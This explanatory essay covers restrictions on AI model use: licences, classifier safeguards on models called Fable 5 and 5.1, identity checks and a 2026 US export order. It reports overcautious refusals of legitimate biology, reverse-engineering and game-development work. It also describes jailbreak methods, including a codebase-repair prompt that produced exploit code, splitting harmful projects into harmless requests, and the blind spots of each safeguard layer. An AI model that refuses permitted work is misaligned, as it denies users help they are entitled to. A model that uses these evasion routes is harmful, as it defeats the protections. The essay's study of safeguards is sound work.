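Some open-weight developers try to make their restrictions apply to everyone who receives the model through behavioural-use licences, which let anyone download and modify a model but forbid certain uses. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. A typical RAIL licence requires anyone who distributes the model, or a version derived from it, to include the same use restrictions in their agreement with the next user. Google's original terms for its Gemma models worked similarly. Meta's Llama licences require distributors to pass on a copy of the licence, which incorporates Meta's acceptable use policy.

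Requiring users to pass on a model's restrictions is a technique taken from open-source software, where some licences require people who modify a program to share the result on the same terms. Those licences rely on copyright: someone who drops the terms loses the right to copy the code. If nobody holds copyright in the weights, the restrictions depend on a separate contract with each user, and one person who leaves out the clause can release everyone who later gets the model through them. Klyman reports the argument that a licensee has no duty to enforce the terms against the next user, and that the original developer cannot sue that user.

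In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, to measure how common these licences are. Only about 650,000 had any licence. Of those, 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences and 12.1% had behavioural-use licences, which would be roughly 79,000 models.

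McDuff and colleagues also ran a website on which developers could generate a licence from ten mandatory and fifteen optional clauses, and people created 308 licences in 14 months. Developers want these licences, but nobody has a good way to check whether users obey them. A scanning tool can find a licensed model inside a program, but it cannot easily detect whether the program uses the model to write advertisements or to spread disinformation. McDuff and colleagues suggest that hidden marks in a model or its outputs could help to trace where material came from, and that the public could report violations. Tracing would show only which model someone used, so a person would still have to judge whether the use was forbidden.

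### How often the terms disappear

As people adapt models, the licences tend to become looser. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) reconstructed family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Models under Meta's Llama 3 licence tended to come earlier in these trees than models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no restrictions on use. Anyone who relies on the Apache label of an adapted model may never learn that Meta had forbidden certain uses of the original.

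Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, compared the declared licences of AI models with those of the software that uses them. They searched GitHub, the main platform for sharing code, for programs that mention any of 9,112 popular models, then analysed the code to confirm that the programs load the models. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a program, the program had a permissive licence that dropped the model's restrictions. Among models with AI-specific licences, only 0.4% of the links led to a program with a licence of the same kind. The 35.5% figure is less extreme because it covers all models, many of which had no restrictions to drop.

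The 0.4% comes from comparing licence labels, so it does not measure how often people use models for forbidden purposes or how many users have avoided a binding contract. The licence on a program usually covers the code its author wrote, and the author may be free to choose any licence for that code. If the program downloads Llama from Meta's official page when it first runs, the user may still have to accept Meta's terms there. However, Jewitt and colleagues note that AI-specific licences commonly require a program to include the model's original terms even when its own code has another licence. By that standard, many programs' authors are probably in breach.

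*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whole supply chains, from training data through models to programs. The researchers searched public code for 363 patterns that indicate a program is loading a model from Hugging Face, then traced each model back to its parent models and datasets. Across 12,180 code projects, 3,988 language models and 708 datasets, 35.4% of items declared no licence.

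At least one licence conflict, where a later licence is more permissive than an earlier one on some point, appeared in 52% of the supply chains. Most of the common conflicts have nothing to do with dangerous uses. Many involve missing licences, or two open-source licences that differ on patents and credit. One of the common patterns, an Apache licence on something that depends on a Llama 2 model, does drop use restrictions, and it accounted for about 4%. The 52% figure therefore shows that record-keeping is poor, but it is much weaker evidence of how often safety terms are dropped.

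Wang and colleagues also reported 60 conflicts to the people responsible. Eleven had been confirmed by the time of writing, and eight of those had been fixed. Some of these losses are evidently mistakes that people will correct once told about them. Jewitt and colleagues likewise found that choosing a different licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. Better tools could therefore keep the terms attached to many more models, although users can still deliberately ignore them.

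### Two attempts to hold the line on Llama

In 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unauthorised copies of its first Llama model. Such notices can work without a lawsuit, because a platform has legal reasons to remove material after a formal complaint. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices. A platform can also remove a model under its own rules, whether or not a court would enforce the developer's licence. But Klyman cites research showing that Hugging Face and GitHub have struggled to enforce their rules across thousands of models, each of which may have its own restrictions.

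A later case involved a prohibited user with far more resources. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company said any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Days later Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors, which required an exception to the ban.

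This case shows nearly every weakness in the legal argument. Meta could not see the use, which became known because the researchers described their work in academic papers. To win a judgment, Meta would have had to show that the researchers had accepted its terms or that it owned the weights. Even then, it would have needed a Chinese court or official to act against the Chinese army. The ban did let Meta say publicly that it had not approved the use and choose which armies it would approve.

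Henderson and Lemley prefer that legislatures prohibit harmful uses directly, since a public authority can then act without relying on a developer's licence. San Francisco's city attorney took a similar approach in August 2024, using California's unfair competition law to sue the operators of websites that used altered open models to create sexual images of people without their consent. Such a law applies even to people who never saw the model's terms, but enforcing it, like enforcing a licence, requires identifying them.

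### Shifting responsibility to the user

Restrictions also help determine who is to blame when something goes wrong. Klyman describes acceptable use policies as a way for developers to shift responsibility and legal liability to their users. Meta's Llama licences go further and require users to cover any third-party claim against Meta over their use of the model. This may be reasonable for a company that builds a product on Llama and has lawyers and insurance. It is much less reasonable for a person in crisis who asks a chatbot about self-harm, and who may be breaking the policy but is in no position to guard against the harm.

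The European Union's AI Act makes a version of this shift by statute. It imposes its heaviest duties on the provider of a high-risk system, such as one used to select job applicants. Under Article 25, a company counts as the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. A recruitment agency that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking CVs therefore takes on the provider's duties, which include managing risks, keeping technical documentation and making human oversight possible. Separate rules apply to companies that modify the underlying model.

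Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

The chatbot's original provider would normally have to cooperate with the agency and give it the information and technical access it needs to comply. Article 25 lifts that duty if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A use restriction can therefore protect a developer even if it does not stop any users, and an agency that ignores the restriction may have to show that its tool is safe without the developer's help.

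## Restrictions on what a model is used for

A developer that serves its own model can read every request as it arrives, which a court or a licensor can't do. This makes limits on outputs much easier to enforce. If a rule forbids the model from writing a working computer virus, the developer can check whether an answer contains one. A limit on use is harder to enforce because it concerns what someone does with the answer afterwards, usually where the developer can't observe it. For example, a request for the weak point in a piece of network software may come from its maintainer or from a thief.

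Legitimate biology research can also resemble dangerous work. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples and warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

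Amazon Web Services acknowledges to customers in *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* that safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from legitimate business need. Police analysts who review threats and health services that process notes on people in crisis may run into refusals. Users can state their purpose, but they may lie about it.

A user can also divide a forbidden project into harmless-looking parts. Most large projects, good or bad, consist mainly of ordinary tasks, so someone who judges the requests one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

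Developers can't observe a user's purpose, so they restrict something observable that tends to go with it, such as the subject of a request or the kind of task. Much of the trouble with use restrictions arises because the subject or task doesn't always match the purpose.

### Asking a model to read a codebase and fix its flaws

After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories of use that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to tell apart. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. High-risk dual uses include writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Security professionals do this work every day, and it differs from criminal work only in who does it and with whose permission. Anthropic intended to block both of these categories entirely. Low-risk dual uses include finding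 flaws that other models can already find, and Anthropic expected to block a large fraction of these requests as a precaution. It did not intend to block benign uses, which include debugging and repairing known flaws.

Suppose a programmer asks the model to read a codebase and fix whatever is wrong with it. Repairing a known flaw is benign, but here the model has to find the flaws first. The same request is low-risk if the model finds only what any good model would find, and high-risk if it finds something that only a top expert could have spotted. The category therefore depends on what is in the code, which may be unknown when the request arrives. The repairs also reveal the flaws in the old version, which other people may still be running.

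The dispute over Fable 5 in June centred on a request like this. Amazon researchers had used prompts to get past the model's safeguards, and it identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report led to the US order that took Fable 5 out of service. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws.

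Anthropic then checked whether attackers had gained anything. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that those answers gave attackers little they lacked, but weaker evidence that the technique would give them little in general, because the same prompt might have found a rarer vulnerability in another codebase.

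Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique anyway, accepting that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. In September it narrowed the restriction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, explains that any user may now search source code for flaws, but the classifiers still block searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software. Defenders normally have their own source code, which attackers often lack.

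This is a clever but rough substitute for knowing the user's purpose. Anyone, including an attacker, can read the source code of open-source software. Anthropic also accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program, such as checking a product their firm has bought.

### What each layer of safeguards can detect

Since no single check is enough, developers combine several.

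| Layer | What it works from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation, including any purpose the user states | Whether the stated purpose is true |
| Classifiers | The conversation and, for Fable, the model's internal activity | What the user does elsewhere or afterwards |
| Account-level monitoring | Patterns across one customer's requests | Work spread over other accounts or other companies' models |
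| Data retention | Stored prompts and answers, which staff can search later | Anything already deleted, and what the user did with the answers |
| Routing to a weaker model | The classifiers' flags | Every harmful request that the classifiers pass |

In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples of how to respond to irresponsible requests. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the GPT-4 era, reports that OpenAI reduced rule-breaking responses by 82% in GPT-4, but users jailbroke it within 24 hours of release. Newer models are harder to break, but users can still deceive them. In its September tests, Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

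Classifiers run separately from the model, so a user who talks the model out of refusing still has to get past them. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic made this point when a researcher claimed in June to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company said that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

Fable's cybersecurity screening has two stages. A probe reads Fable's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the conversation. Presumably the second model takes too much compute to run on all traffic. Anthropic trained it on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testers. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which Fable works with little supervision, because it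 considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on a benchmark in which models write exploits for a web browser's code. Flagging took an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so the model did some work before it was blocked. The benchmark's tasks are also stated openly, and the detection rate would probably be lower against someone who disguised them.

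Account-level monitoring and data retention are the main defences against a harmful project split into harmless-looking requests, because they let staff examine the requests together. Staff who learn of a new jailbreak can also search old traffic for it. Anthropic said that its 30-day retention rule for Fable traffic caused real difficulties with customers, and the rule is harder to apply on other companies' clouds. Clifford notes that monitoring can compromise privacy, although a developer can learn about broad patterns of misuse without having staff read individual conversations.

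Routing makes a mistaken flag less harmful, since the user gets a weaker model's answer instead of none. The developer also has to decide whether to tell users that their request was rerouted. At first Anthropic didn't tell users about one set of Fable 5's safeguards, those against speeding up the development of rival frontier models. It apologised within days (the apology is reproduced in Willison, 2026). It explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, whereas it could target invisible ones more narrowly and ship them sooner with very few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the fallback visible. Attackers who see a block know to try something else, but when a block is invisible, honest users can't tell that the company has held anything back.

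### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours, and it is much more useful to an attacker whose plan has several steps, since one technique may work for every step.

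In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that none had yet found a universal jailbreak. The company suspected that no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and thought someone would probably find a universal one eventually. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, later tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

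The company has since proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. A jailbreak's level depends on:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

The first one changes over time. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that lets a model discover Log4Shell, a real flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

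In September Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak, the highest rating, for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This differs from its claim in June, and it doesn't rule out that someone has found a universal jailbreak. If a universal jailbreak took a specialist months to find and only a trusted tester knew about it, it would score zero for ease of discovery and might not be rated critical, although Anthropic can raise a rating at its discretion.

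Outside testing was also broadly favourable. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, found that Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 all resisted most automated attacks. These results cannot be assumed to hold for other developers' models, because Timm and colleagues measured a more than hundredfold spread in the cost of defeating safeguards.

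### Why most flags are false

When misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people. Let s be the share of sessions that involve misuse, d the share of those that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

s · d / (s · d + (1 − s) · f)

Suppose there are a million sessions. Let d be 99.3%, the share of the exploit benchmark that Fable's safeguards caught, and let the mistake rate f be 1%, a number made up for this example.

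| Share of sessions that are misuse | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,930 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 993 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

In the last row, the classifier flags 99 of 100 misuse sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Catching every misuse session would add only one correct flag. Cutting the share of harmless sessions flagged to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false flags, but only 9% of the remaining flags would be correct.

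Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards would trigger in under 5% of sessions, which is consistent with this. If they triggered in 4% of sessions and one session in 10,000 involved misuse, at most one in 400 flagged sessions involved misuse. Many of the others would have been flagged by design, since a safety margin is meant to block requests that are probably harmless.

A developer can therefore send flagged requests to a weaker model automatically, but banning people after a single flag would be reckless. Even a rule that required several flags could ban harmless users, because false flags are not spread evenly. A penetration tester, whose job is to break into clients' systems with their permission, might set off the classifier every working day, and the account's record would look a lot like an attacker's. If each harmless session instead had an independent 1% chance of a flag, only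 about one harmless user in 9,000 would get three or more flags in ten sessions.

### What strictness has cost

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, retrained the classifier, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. People asking about symptoms or lab results could expect far fewer interruptions. The system still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

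The 85% is a relative figure, and it doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes or how many harmful requests get through. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't say how often it misses such research. Without both numbers, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from a looser setting.

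Anthropic measured overblocking in cybersecurity on real traffic. It sampled cyber-related sessions from two older models, had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive ones, and compared how often each newer model's safeguards would have blocked them. Fable 5.1's safeguards would have blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's.

Users have also complained about refusals on subjects that aren't dangerous. In October, they reported that Claude was refusing harmless reverse-engineering (working out how a finished program operates) and wouldn't help some game developers with their own projects. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* linked this to an alleged new rule against recreating existing games, apparently a response to a flood of cloned titles. Requests also seldom show whether someone owns the game they are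 working on.

### Whether the cost is worth accepting

The argument for strictness is that missing a dangerous request can do far more harm than blocking a legitimate one. In the last row of the table, there are about 100 false flags for each correct one. If each false flag takes up ten minutes of a user's time, users lose about 17 hours in total, which is a small loss if the correct flag prevents a ransomware attack, let alone an epidemic. Anthropic also argues that broad blocking let everyone else use Fable 5 sooner. It estimated that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed general release by weeks or months.

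But that sum is right only if the block stops the attacker. If another model gives the same help, the attacker loses ten minutes as well. AWS advises customers whose work is refused to identify models whose policies permit it and test which ones complete it, and people with worse motives can do the same. A professional virologist loses much more than ten minutes, because the best public model is of little use for their work. Defenders and medical researchers often lose the most, though their work would reduce the risks that the safeguards address.

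Critics also object to a company deciding who gets to do what kind of research. After Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with AI development, Fortune (2026) quoted one critic as saying that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific and technological progress and is "net negative for humanity".

Strict restrictions are much easier to justify in biology than in code repair. Anthropic's assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else, and a single successful attack could be catastrophic. With the codebase request, weaker models found the same flaws, so blocking it hindered defenders while doing almost nothing to stop attackers. Anthropic seems to agree, since it opened source-code searches to everyone while continuing to divert dual-use biology requests.

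A developer that finds both the risk and the overblocking unacceptable can also hold the model back. On 30 November, three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had released Fable 5 behind broad filters and refined them afterwards.

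## Restrictions on who may use a model

A request seldom reveals its purpose, so developers and governments also restrict who may send one. These rules can depend on a user's location, nationality, age or profession, or on who owns the user's company. A provider can enforce a rule only if it has evidence of the relevant attribute, and it knows very little about most users. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the American free-market think tank R Street, says that the provider of a cloud model normally has an email address, an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and a registration form that doesn't ask for nationality.

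| Attribute | Evidence a provider may have | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Location | IP address, billing address | The user can disguise the first and borrow the second |
| Company ownership | Registration number, company records | The records may name only the next company in a chain |
| Nationality | A passport, if the provider asks for one | It doesn't show whether the holder has the right to live elsewhere |
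| Age | The user's own statement, behaviour, a selfie, an ID | People lie, and estimates from faces are approximate |
| Profession | Work email, employer's confirmation, professional register | It shows what someone's job is, not what a request is for |

An IP address suggests where a connection comes from, but it is no evidence of citizenship. A Canadian programmer working in Texas, for example, has an American IP address. It is also weak evidence of location, because anyone can buy a virtual private network (VPN), which routes the connection through a computer in another country.

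### Regions and owners

Anthropic's terms of service forbid the use of its models in certain regions, including China. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic conceded that companies from those regions were still getting access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. A Chinese group's office in Singapore has a Singaporean IP address and probably a Singaporean bank account, so it can pass a location check without disguising anything.

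In September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations from using its models if their ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such a region. Anthropic's main argument was that these companies can be legally compelled to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer.

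The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cited the Financial Times' view that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Anthropic can easily recognise companies of that size, but smaller ones take more work. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singaporean firm that owns 60% of a Dutch one, the Chinese company is entitled to only 36% of the Dutch firm's profits, but it can probably control the Dutch firm through its majority stake in the Singaporean one. Anthropic's wording about control seems to cover this case, but Anthropic would have to trace both links to apply it. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks organisations it verifies for a legal name, an address and a registration number, and for photo ID from the applicant. The list doesn't include the organisation's owners.

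Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted that OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, so the new part of Anthropic's rule was its ownership test. Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini API also limited the service to listed countries and to users aged 18 or over.

### Photo IDs, selfies and ages

In April 2026 Anthropic began checking the identity of some users. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quoted the company as saying it did so in a "small number of cases". Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or during what it calls routine integrity checks. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* observed that the company hadn't specified the use cases.

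The user photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona Identities, compares the face with the document and checks that a living person is in front of the camera. Anthropic accepts passports, national identity cards and driving licences from most countries. It refuses scans, student cards, temporary paper IDs and digital licences stored on a phone.

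Passing this check does not necessarily show a person's nationality. A driving licence usually doesn't state the holder's citizenship, and US states issue licences to foreign residents. The check gives Anthropic good evidence of who the account holder is, which helps it enforce a ban, but does not establish where that person may lawfully use the model.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that organisations might have to verify themselves with a government ID before using its most advanced models through the API. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

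Age rules rely on lighter checks. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that users confirm they are 18 or over when they open an account, and that the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. Users can then appeal through Yoti, an age-checking firm that estimates age from a selfie or checks an ID and sends Anthropic only a pass or fail. Anthropic gives no error rates. If the estimates were typically off by two years, they would separate most 12-year-olds from adults but often misclassify people aged 17 or 19.

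### The order of 12 June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed a much stricter rule on who could use them. In a letter, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, which News Times carried as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

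The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so that night it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government and the company disagree about what led to the order. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said that officials had asked Anthropic to pause the release after another company reported a jailbreak, and turned to export controls when this failed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denied any refusal and said that the first call contained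 no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new frontier model releases. The company does think the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

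The White House may also have acted because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to a source cited by Albergotti (2026) in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

A restriction based on nationality was poorly suited to either concern. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as well as a foreign criminal can. A Chinese group that had gained access to Mythos had already got past a much tighter restriction, since Anthropic was giving the model only to selected organisations. The government more likely targeted foreigners because the law it had available was export law, which concerns foreigners.

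### Who kept access, and how the rest got it back

Anthropic had given the earlier Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, and some of them kept it after the order, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). They included Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos. The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which probably explains why these organisations kept the preview. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. So did the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026). The shutdown therefore stopped testing by one of the bodies best placed to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

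Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, which Lutnick sent on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5, remained under the original order and was still offline.

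Four days later the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with its new classifier. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It opened them to the public in July. A provider can limit access to a list of partners from the first day.

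### Why a rule about some users shut out all of them

A provider that can't tell permitted users from forbidden ones must either admit some forbidden users or exclude some permitted ones. Anthropic's own regional rules also rest on weak evidence, and under those rules the company lets people in and accepts that some of them are lying. Under the June order, it shut everyone out. Its evidence was no better or worse than before, but admitting a forbidden user could now be a crime.

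If a service has 100 million foreign users and a hurried nationality check wrongly passes 1% of them, a million people still have access. The government could treat each person's access as an unlicensed export, and no company's lawyers would accept that risk.

Passports alone would not have been enough to apply the order, which used the legal term "foreign person". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the term excludes US citizens and lawful residents. A French engineer with a green card could have used Fable 5, but a Canadian colleague on a temporary work visa could not. Anthropic would therefore have needed proof of immigration status from anyone who had only a foreign passport. The term also covers companies incorporated abroad, whereas Anthropic's own rule depends on ownership. The order's definition therefore includes a Canadian law firm, which Anthropic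 allows, and excludes an American subsidiary of a Chinese group, which Anthropic bars.

Many people use Anthropic's models without logging in to Anthropic. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that foreign staff may reach a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool, a sales platform or an autonomous agent that calls the API. In such cases only the customer can know who is using the model. The firm suggests that companies identify which of their users are foreign nationals, which would move much of the enforcement work from Anthropic to thousands of personnel departments.

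R Street calls compliance "completely impossible" and gives the example of a foreign-born engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The example is weak because US employers must check that their staff are allowed to work, so Anthropic knows more about its engineers' status than about any customer's. Anthropic could have barred those engineers, although it may have needed some of them to fix the jailbreak. Customers were harder to check, and the order took effect on a Friday evening, which left no time to do so. With several months' notice, Anthropic could have demanded documents from direct customers and required business customers to vouch for their staff. These checks would have been slow and would have missed some people, but they might have been good enough for a regulator that tolerated some error.

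On 26 June the government replaced the nationality restriction with a list of organisations that could use the model. Their foreign employees could use it too, so nobody had to sort individuals by nationality. On 30 June the government dropped the restriction on users, after Anthropic had tightened a restriction on what the model could be used for.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The order also depended on a doubtful reading of the law. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but has never issued one this broad.

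Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence bodies in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these powers against every foreigner.

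It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Export rules do treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but the department said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology did not count as a release.

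The government has two plausible replies. The first is that access might amount to a slow release of the technology, because users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's essay compares this to ordinary software. A determined engineer can reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country exempts finished programs. The second reply is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, if they contain information needed to build something that export law already covers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds this arguable. But it would justify blocking only those answers, and the government would still have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block them.

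Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June after its Canadian developers, who work from Canada, lost access to the model they relied on. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers, and called the harm to its business "existential". The company dropped the suit once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the case produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful.

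The threat of another order therefore remains. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate before a release, and that such letters need no sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026). Among the committee's Democrats, Pramila Jayapal raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks objected to making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

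### Stricter identity checks

Anthropic argues that responsibility "starts with knowing who is using it". The strongest argument for checking more users' identities is that it would help make bans last. A banned user can now open a new account in minutes with a new email address. If every account required an identity document and a live face scan that matched it, an attacker who needed 20 accounts would need 20 documents and 20 willing people. That would stop most novices working alone, and it might deter others because an account in a real name gives the police a lead.

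An identity check would do much less against organised groups. They can pay people to pass the check and hand over the account, and resellers already do this for customers. A state can issue its agents with genuine passports. Checking who uses a model also doesn't control what happens to its answers. R Street points out that nothing in the June order stopped an American from querying the model and forwarding the results abroad.

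Identity checks mostly burden honest people. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Persona collects templates of facial geometry, which count as biometric data. If this data is stolen, people can't change their faces as they would a password. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images, that Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to decide an appeal, and that it doesn't train models on them. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users were still worried about what else might happen to their data. Others won't be able to comply because their ID has expired or exists only on a phone. Anthropic offers several attempts and a help form, but if 1% of 100 million honest users permanently failed the check, a million people would lose the service.

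Yoti's age check shows how a provider could check users less intrusively. Yoti deletes the images and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed, which is enough to enforce an age limit. This method doesn't work for bans, because a provider can't recognise a returning user unless somebody has stored a record of an earlier visit.

Checking the identity of only those who want the most dangerous capabilities seems easier to justify than checking everyone. A virologist who submits a passport scan may get unrestricted answers about pathogens in return, and there are few enough virologists for staff to review each application properly. Someone who wants help with a cover letter poses almost no risk and would gain nothing from being checked.

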